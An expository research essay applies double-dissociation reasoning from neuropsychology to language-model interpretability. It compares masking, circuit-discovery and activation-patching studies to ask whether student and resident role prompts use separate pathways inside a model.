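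In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) showed that damage to a network without separate modules for the two tasks can produce the same pattern. The network learned to pronounce 40 words through their meanings. Forward connections produced a rough version of a word's meaning, and a loop of "clean-up" units refined it. Removing 20 per cent of one set of forward connections mainly impaired the reading of abstract words. Removing 70 per cent of the connections into the clean-up units impaired the reading of concrete words more than abstract ones. All the connections processed both kinds of word, but concrete words had more features of meaning in this network and so relied more on the clean-up loop.

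The exact connections removed also matter. According to *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, lesions at either of Plaut's two sites could leave some networks worse at abstract words and others worse at concrete ones. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (2000) also found apparent double dissociations in a network with a single route, which they attribute to the tails of a bell curve. If researchers damage a network often enough and compare the most extreme results, two of them will look like opposite deficits.

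Davies replies that these demonstrations refute only the claim that a double dissociation proves two modules exist, which neuropsychologists didn't need. Davies argues that a double dissociation is evidence for the theory that best explains it, and can still shift the balance between theories, as KF's case did. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, sees the dispute with Plaut as largely about the word "module", since the two lesion sites do contribute to the two kinds of word to different degrees. He also warns that very small networks produce spurious double dissociations because a single unit can have a large effect, and that these disappear in larger networks.

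I find this reply convincing, but accepting it makes it harder to show that two prompts use separate pathways. If we replace lesions with masks and tasks with prompts, Plaut's result corresponds to two prompts that use the same units to different degrees. A language model's size doesn't rule out Bullinaria's problem either, because losing three neurons can cripple Gemma-7B.

Some rival explanations are easy to test. Suppose the accuracy drops are as follows.

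| | Student prompt | Resident prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Student mask | 30 | 15 |
| Resident mask | 2 | 6 |

Each mask does more damage under its own prompt than under the other, and the interaction is 19 points. But one shared system could produce these numbers if the student mask were more destructive overall, and if performance under the student prompt withstood light damage and then collapsed while performance under the resident prompt declined steadily. The student mask does more damage than the resident mask under both prompts, so the result fails the stricter criterion for cross-prompt masking. In 1988, Tim Shallice required the equivalent comparison between patients for the same reason.

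Random masks can test the bell-curve explanation. For each random mask $R_k$, let $d_k = D_A(R_k) - D_B(R_k)$ be the difference between its drops under the two prompts. The interaction for a pair of random masks is

$$I_{jk} = d_j - d_k.$$

If $d_k$ is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 2 points, $I_{jk}$ has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, and about 5 per cent of random pairs will have an interaction beyond ±5.5 points. An interaction of 5 points between the student and resident masks would then be unremarkable. This check needs no extra runs if the researcher has already run the same random masks under both prompts.

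### Combining, restoring and tracing

Researchers studying a language model have advantages over neuropsychologists. They can apply every mask to the same network, whereas two patients may have differed before their injuries. They can also reverse the damage.

Masking units in combination is the most direct way to find backups. Twelve neurons have 4,096 subsets, which is manageable, but a mask of 1,000 units has nearly half a million pairs. A researcher can instead split the larger mask into ten blocks of 100 and mask each block and each pair of blocks, which takes 55 runs per prompt. If masking two blocks together has a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, this positive surplus suggests that the blocks compensate for each other. A negative surplus suggests that they form a chain. If the surplus differs between the student and resident prompts, the prompts differ in a way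 that the full mask may hide.

Backups outside the mask require a different search. Following Gong and colleagues, the researcher masks the selected units $S$ and scores every other unit $u$ by

$$\text{growth}_u = \text{effect of } u \text{ with } S \text{ masked} - \text{effect of } u \text{ with } S \text{ intact}.$$

The subtraction matters because some units have large effects whether or not $S$ is present, and without it a search for backup units can pick up these shared units. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers together with the eight heads that had the largest effects once the name movers were gone. This shifted the output on unrelated text more than three times as much as removing the name movers with the eight heads whose effects had grown the most.

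To test whether one block is sufficient, the researcher masks all ten blocks, restores that block's original values, and measures how much of the lead returns. In a more demanding test, the researcher keeps only the proposed pathway and replaces everything else with averages. Gong and colleagues did this for the name movers' circuit and checked whether removing the name movers affected the circuit as it affects the full model. The two effects differed by 0.47 logits when the circuit had no backups and by 0.24 logits after they added the eight heads with the most growth.

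None of these tests shows which units affect each other directly. Ahmad and colleagues looked for likely connections in the weights by comparing the vector that a core neuron writes with the patterns that later components respond to. The closer the match, the more strongly the later component tended to respond to the core, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. The match doesn't show whether the later component supports or opposes the core, and it misses indirect routes. The weights are also the same under every prompt, so they can only provide a shortlist of connections to test. To find out whether the model uses a connection differently under the student and resident prompts, the researcher has to change the signal along that connection under each prompt, for example by path patching.

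## What do other methods find when they compare prompts?

Circuit researchers often score the connections between a model's parts instead of the units inside them. In 2026 several groups did this for prompts that set the same task in different ways. Some found almost no shared connections, while others found that most of the relevant parts were the same. None of these groups selected units for being highly active, so their results are an independent check on what a masking test ought to find and what it could miss.

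### Two groups of grammar sentences

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) studied how GPT-2 small chooses between a singular and a plural verb. The model had to continue sentences such as "The senators like to watch television shows and" or "The teachers the parent". They used 15 sentence templates and paired each prompt with a version that switched the noun determining the verb's form between singular and plural.

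Their score for a connection extends the attribution score from one gradient to many. They move the input from the altered prompt to the original in $K$ small steps (200 in this experiment) and compute

$$\text{score}(e) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_e}\bigg|_{\text{step } k}\left(a_e^{k+1} - a_e^{k}\right),$$

where $a_e$ is the activation that connection $e$ carries and $F$ is the right verb form's lead in probability. A connection carries many numbers, so they add up the scores of all of them.

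The small steps help when two parts back each other up. In the earlier example with $F = 3\min(1, a+b) - 1$, both units had an attribution score of 0. If both rise together from 0 to 1, the gradient is 3 for the first half and 0 for the second, so each unit now scores 1.5. A fully dormant backup would still score 0 because its activation never changes.

For each of 1,000 prompts, Wu and colleagues kept the highest-scoring connections as a circuit and fixed all the others at their values from the altered prompt. They chose a size at which the circuits came, on average, within 20 per cent of the full model's behaviour. The circuits fell into two groups according to the template, overlapping substantially within each group and hardly at all between them.

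The templates may explain the split. In six of the 15, the noun that determines the verb is the last word of the prompt, so the information is already at the position where the model predicts the verb. In the other nine, attention has to bring it from an earlier word. A model could apply one grammar rule and still need different connections for the two kinds of template. A role line in front of an exam question doesn't move the question's words relative to each other, so there is less reason to expect such a clean split between a student prompt and a resident prompt.

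In one pair of sentences, the effect of applying a circuit to the wrong template depended on the direction of the swap. After "The teachers the parent", the correct verb form led by 0.12 in the full model, but the wrong form led by 0.22 when only the circuit from the senators sentence was active. The reverse swap only reduced the correct form's lead in the senators sentence, from 0.35 to 0.26. The two circuits had an overlap of 0.13.

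If two role prompts differed this much, cross-prompt masking should detect it easily, because the masks would share few units. A null result from a well-controlled test would be good evidence against a split of this size. But smaller differences are more common. In a set of models trained on code, Wu and colleagues found average overlaps of 0.21 to 0.45 between templates.

### Circuits that work in only one direction

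Low overlap does not show that two circuits do different things, so it helps to test whether one can replace the other. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, did this for four tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They varied the difficulty, the sentence structure or the vocabulary of the prompts and selected the top 5 per cent of connections for each variant, using a close relative of the score above. They then measured each circuit's faithfulness,

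$$f(C) = \frac{F(C) - F(\varnothing)}{F(\text{full model}) - F(\varnothing)},$$

where $F$ is the right answer's lead in logits, $F(C)$ is the lead when only the circuit's connections respond to the prompt, and $F(\varnothing)$ is the lead when none do. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the model's lead, and values above 1 are possible.

The average overlap between circuits for variants of a task ranged from 0.30 to 0.66, depending on the task, the model and the kind of change. Circuits from two halves of the same variant overlapped by 0.58, and random circuits by 0.026. The upper part of the range is therefore about what one would expect from measuring a single circuit twice. However, 0.58 can't be the upper limit in every case, because one pair of variants reached 0.86.

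Three comparisons show that the overlap is a weak predictor of whether a circuit transfers. In the names task, the model has to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John. The last two columns give the borrowed circuit's faithfulness, with the faithfulness of the variant's own circuit in brackets.

| Variants A and B | Model | Overlap | A's circuit on B | B's circuit on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
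| "sum of 20 and 40", "how much is 20 plus 40" | Llama | 0.51–0.56 | 0.97–1.03 (1.00) | 0.97–1.03 (1.00) |
| Two names, three names | Llama | about 0.5 | 0.57 (0.98) | 0.98 (0.90) |
| Names, letters ("Person X") | GPT-2 small | 0.30 | 0.56 (0.83) | 0.60 (0.73) |

The circuits for the two wordings of a sum are interchangeable, although they share only about half of their combined connections. The circuits for two and three names share nearly as many, but the two-name circuit is a poor substitute for the three-name circuit. In the last row, neither circuit can fully replace the other.

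Rai and colleagues counted a transfer as a failure only if the borrowed circuit fell short of the variant's own circuit by more than resampling the test prompts would explain. Of 136 pairs, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither. They treat failure in both directions as evidence of different mechanisms. Three of the seven pairs that failed in both directions are the swap from names to letters, which failed in all three models. Two of the other four barely qualify, because one of the two shortfalls in each exceeds the threshold by less than 2 points.

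One-way transfer can mean that one pathway contains the other. A model that handles three names may use everything it needs for two, plus some extra connections. If the masks reflect this, the three-name mask contains the two-name mask and more. Both masks would then do equal damage under the two-name prompt, but the larger one would do more under the three-name prompt. The interaction would be positive, but the tie under the two-name prompt means the result would fail the stricter criterion for cross-prompt masking. A role study that relied on that criterion alone would miss this kind of difference. One-way transfer can also occur because one of the circuits performs poorly even on its own prompts.

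Rai and colleagues also pooled prompts from two unrelated tasks, addition and remembering which object is in which box. In Llama, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box task, and the box circuit had 0.12 on addition. A circuit selected on an equal mixture of both tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. It shared 28 per cent of its connections with both original circuits, 15 per cent with only the addition circuit and 55 per cent with only the box circuit. A mask selected on pooled student and resident prompts could likewise contain a separate pathway for each role. If it did, similar accuracy drops under both prompts would not be evidence of a shared pathway.

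### The same head with different input

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, looked at what the connections carry as well as which ones the model uses. Their method starts from the score that determines how much an attention head at position $i$ attends to position $j$. With $x_i$ and $x_j$ for the hidden states, this score is

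$$x_i^{\top}\,\Omega\, x_j = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_i \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot x_j).$$

The sum splits the head's matrix $\Omega$ into pairs of directions $u_k$ and $v_k$ with weights $\sigma_k$. Because the hidden state is a running total, Franco and colleagues can calculate how much each earlier part of the model contributes to the score along each direction. They call each contribution a signal.

1. Start with the heads that directly affect the answer.
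2. For each one, rank the signals by their effect on where the head attends.
3. Remove the top signals one by one until the head no longer attends there. The removed signals become connections in the circuit.
4. Repeat this for the heads that sent those signals.

This gives a circuit for a single prompt, without an altered version for comparison. Franco and colleagues applied it to the names task with two orders of names and 15 wordings. The answer is the first name in "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to" and the second in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". The circuits in GPT-2 small formed two clusters, one for each order, and the wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits formed many smaller clusters that corresponded to the wording.

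The two clusters in GPT-2 small still share important parts. One of the name movers, head 9 in layer 9, copies the answer in both, but it uses different signals to find the right name. When the answer is the second name, four earlier heads mark that name with a signal that Franco and colleagues describe as "second item in a parallel pair". When the answer is the first name, the head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, and only 63 per cent of the signals in GPT-2 small had a description that passed a statistical check, so the exact wording is not very reliable, but the difference between the signals does not depend on the descriptions.

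The multilingual model mGPT also used many of the same parts for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese versions of the task, but some of the signals were specific to a language. Spanish and Portuguese prompts had the most similar circuits.

Here the same units carry different values, a difference that zeroing can barely detect. If a role line changes only the signals between shared parts, zero ablation should produce a null result.

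### Instructions and examples

A prompt can describe a task ("The capital city of Japan is") or give examples of it ("England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:"). In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared these two styles on 17 simple tasks, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

Yang and colleagues compared each attention head's output with the vector for every token in the vocabulary and listed the ten closest tokens. Some heads produced words for the task rather than the answer. Head 25 in layer 16, for example, produced words like "cities" for both prompts above, and "companies" when the task was to name a product's manufacturer. They call a head a lexical task head for a prompting style if at least one of its ten tokens matches a prepared list of task words in at least 10 per cent of the prompts. On average, the two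 styles shared 73 per cent of a task's lexical task heads.

To test whether the shared heads also do the same thing for instructions as for examples, the researchers averaged the heads' outputs over many prompts, scaled them up and inserted them into the model as it processed a prompt that only said "Japan:". Outputs from instructions and from examples improved accuracy to a similar degree, while outputs from a related task (naming the currency) did not. The effect ranged from about 10 to 90 per cent of task performance.

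The styles and wordings differed mainly in how strongly they activated these heads. Prompts that led to correct answers produced larger outputs from the heads, and increasing those outputs fixed some failed prompts. This fits the idea that prompts use the same units to different degrees. In the study by Liang and colleagues, medical role prompts barely changed accuracy. If the same idea applies, they should activate the shared heads about equally, and similar drops under masking would be unsurprising.

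The selection rule may exaggerate how much the two styles share. A head qualifies only if its output names the task, which excludes heads that detect the pattern in a list of examples without naming the task. Yang and colleagues also measured the overlap only on prompts the model answered correctly.

Davidson and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Do Different Prompting Methods Yield a Common Task Representation in Language Models?* (May 2025). They used function vectors, which are built by summing the average outputs of the attention heads that do most to trigger a task. Adding such a vector to the model's activations can make it perform the task even when the prompt doesn't specify it. Vectors built from instructions and vectors built from examples both worked, but they came from mostly different heads. The researchers concluded that the two kinds of prompt engage different,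 partly overlapping mechanisms.

These results are compatible, since instructions and examples could trigger a task through different heads and still share the heads that name it. Together, the results show that a null result from masking applies only to the units in the mask. For example, masking lexical task heads might lower accuracy equally for instructions and examples, while masking the heads behind one of the function vectors might affect mainly one prompt style.

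### Copying activations between personas

The work closest to the medical role test is *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, in which Poonia and Jain studied in 2025 how an assigned persona affects a model's answers to objective questions. In patching between personas, the researcher writes one component's activations from persona B's run into persona A's. If $F$ is the lead of one answer over another, the share of the difference that passes through the component is

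$$\frac{F_{A \leftarrow B} - F_A}{F_B - F_A}.$$

Suppose the lead is 2.0 under the student prompt and 0.5 under the resident prompt. If copying one attention layer from the resident run lowers the student's lead to 1.1, the share is 0.9 / 1.5, or 60 per cent. The share is unreliable on questions where the two personas produce nearly the same lead, because the denominator is then close to 0.

Poonia and Jain found that early MLP layers turn the persona's words into a richer representation, which the middle attention layers use to shape the answer. They also identified attention heads that attend disproportionately to racial and colour-based identities.

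So a researcher can trace a route by which a persona influences an answer. Different personas may share that route, since the same layers could carry information about any of them. The choice of units therefore matters a great deal in a masking test. A mask of late MLP neurons at the last token could miss both steps of the route, because the persona's words come earlier in the prompt and attention brings the information forward. Equal accuracy drops under such a mask would be almost no evidence about how the persona affects the answer.

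### Why the answers differ

Franco and colleagues found that the order of the names splits GPT-2 small's circuits into two clusters. Rai and colleagues tested the same contrast in the same model, and the circuit for prompts with the answer second worked almost as well on answer-first prompts as those prompts' own circuit (0.55 against 0.59). The answer-first circuit failed on answer-second prompts (0.52, against 0.85 for their own circuit). The studies disagree partly because Franco and colleagues treat two connections between the same parts as different if they carry signals along different directions, whereas Rai and colleagues treat them as the same.

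Similar results can also look different when one is reported as a percentage. If two equally large sets of heads share 73 per cent of their members, their overlap as defined for masks is 0.73 / 1.27, or 0.57. Yang and colleagues don't say in their main description how they calculate the percentage. If they calculate it this way, their evidence for shared mechanisms would fall within the range of 0.30 to 0.66 that Rai and colleagues present as evidence of difference.

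The scoring method can matter even more. When Rai and colleagues used the ordinary single-gradient attribution score, six of seven circuits for the names task in GPT-2 small recovered less than 30 per cent of the model's lead on their own prompts. When they used many small steps instead, all seven recovered more than half. A role mask selected with a single gradient could fail in the same way, and a null result would then reflect a poor mask rather than a shared pathway. Comparing the role mask with random masks would reveal the problem.

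Cut-offs also affect how separate two circuits appear. In Llama, the circuits for addition and for objects in boxes were almost useless on each other's task until the addition circuit contained about 10 per cent of the model's connections and the box circuit about 20 per cent.

Model size seems to explain less. Replacing names with letters produced an overlap of 0.30 in GPT-2 small and 0.38 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has more than 60 times as many parameters. In both models, the circuits failed to transfer in either direction. GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M are about the same size but responded to different features of the prompt. A result about role prompts in Qwen2.5 may therefore not hold in another model family, even at the same size.

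For the medical case, the kind of change made to the prompt probably matters most. Rewording a sum left the circuits interchangeable, and rewording an instruction similarly left the judge circuits of Feldhus and colleagues close to their split-half ceiling. Changing the structure of a sentence or the kind of name had larger effects. A role line leaves the question and its options intact, so it is more like a rewording than a new template, although Huang and colleagues found with expert and non-expert prompts that a role can still change whether a model answers at all. The most likely difference between a student prompt and a resident prompt is therefore in the signals that shared parts of the model carry or in how strongly those parts respond.

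A transfer test could examine this more directly. The researcher would pair each exam question with an altered version that has a different correct answer. They would use these pairs to find a circuit under the student prompt and measure its faithfulness under the resident prompt, then repeat the test with the prompts swapped. If both transfers succeeded, the researcher could copy the activations on the shared connections from one role's run into the other's to see whether they carry the same information.
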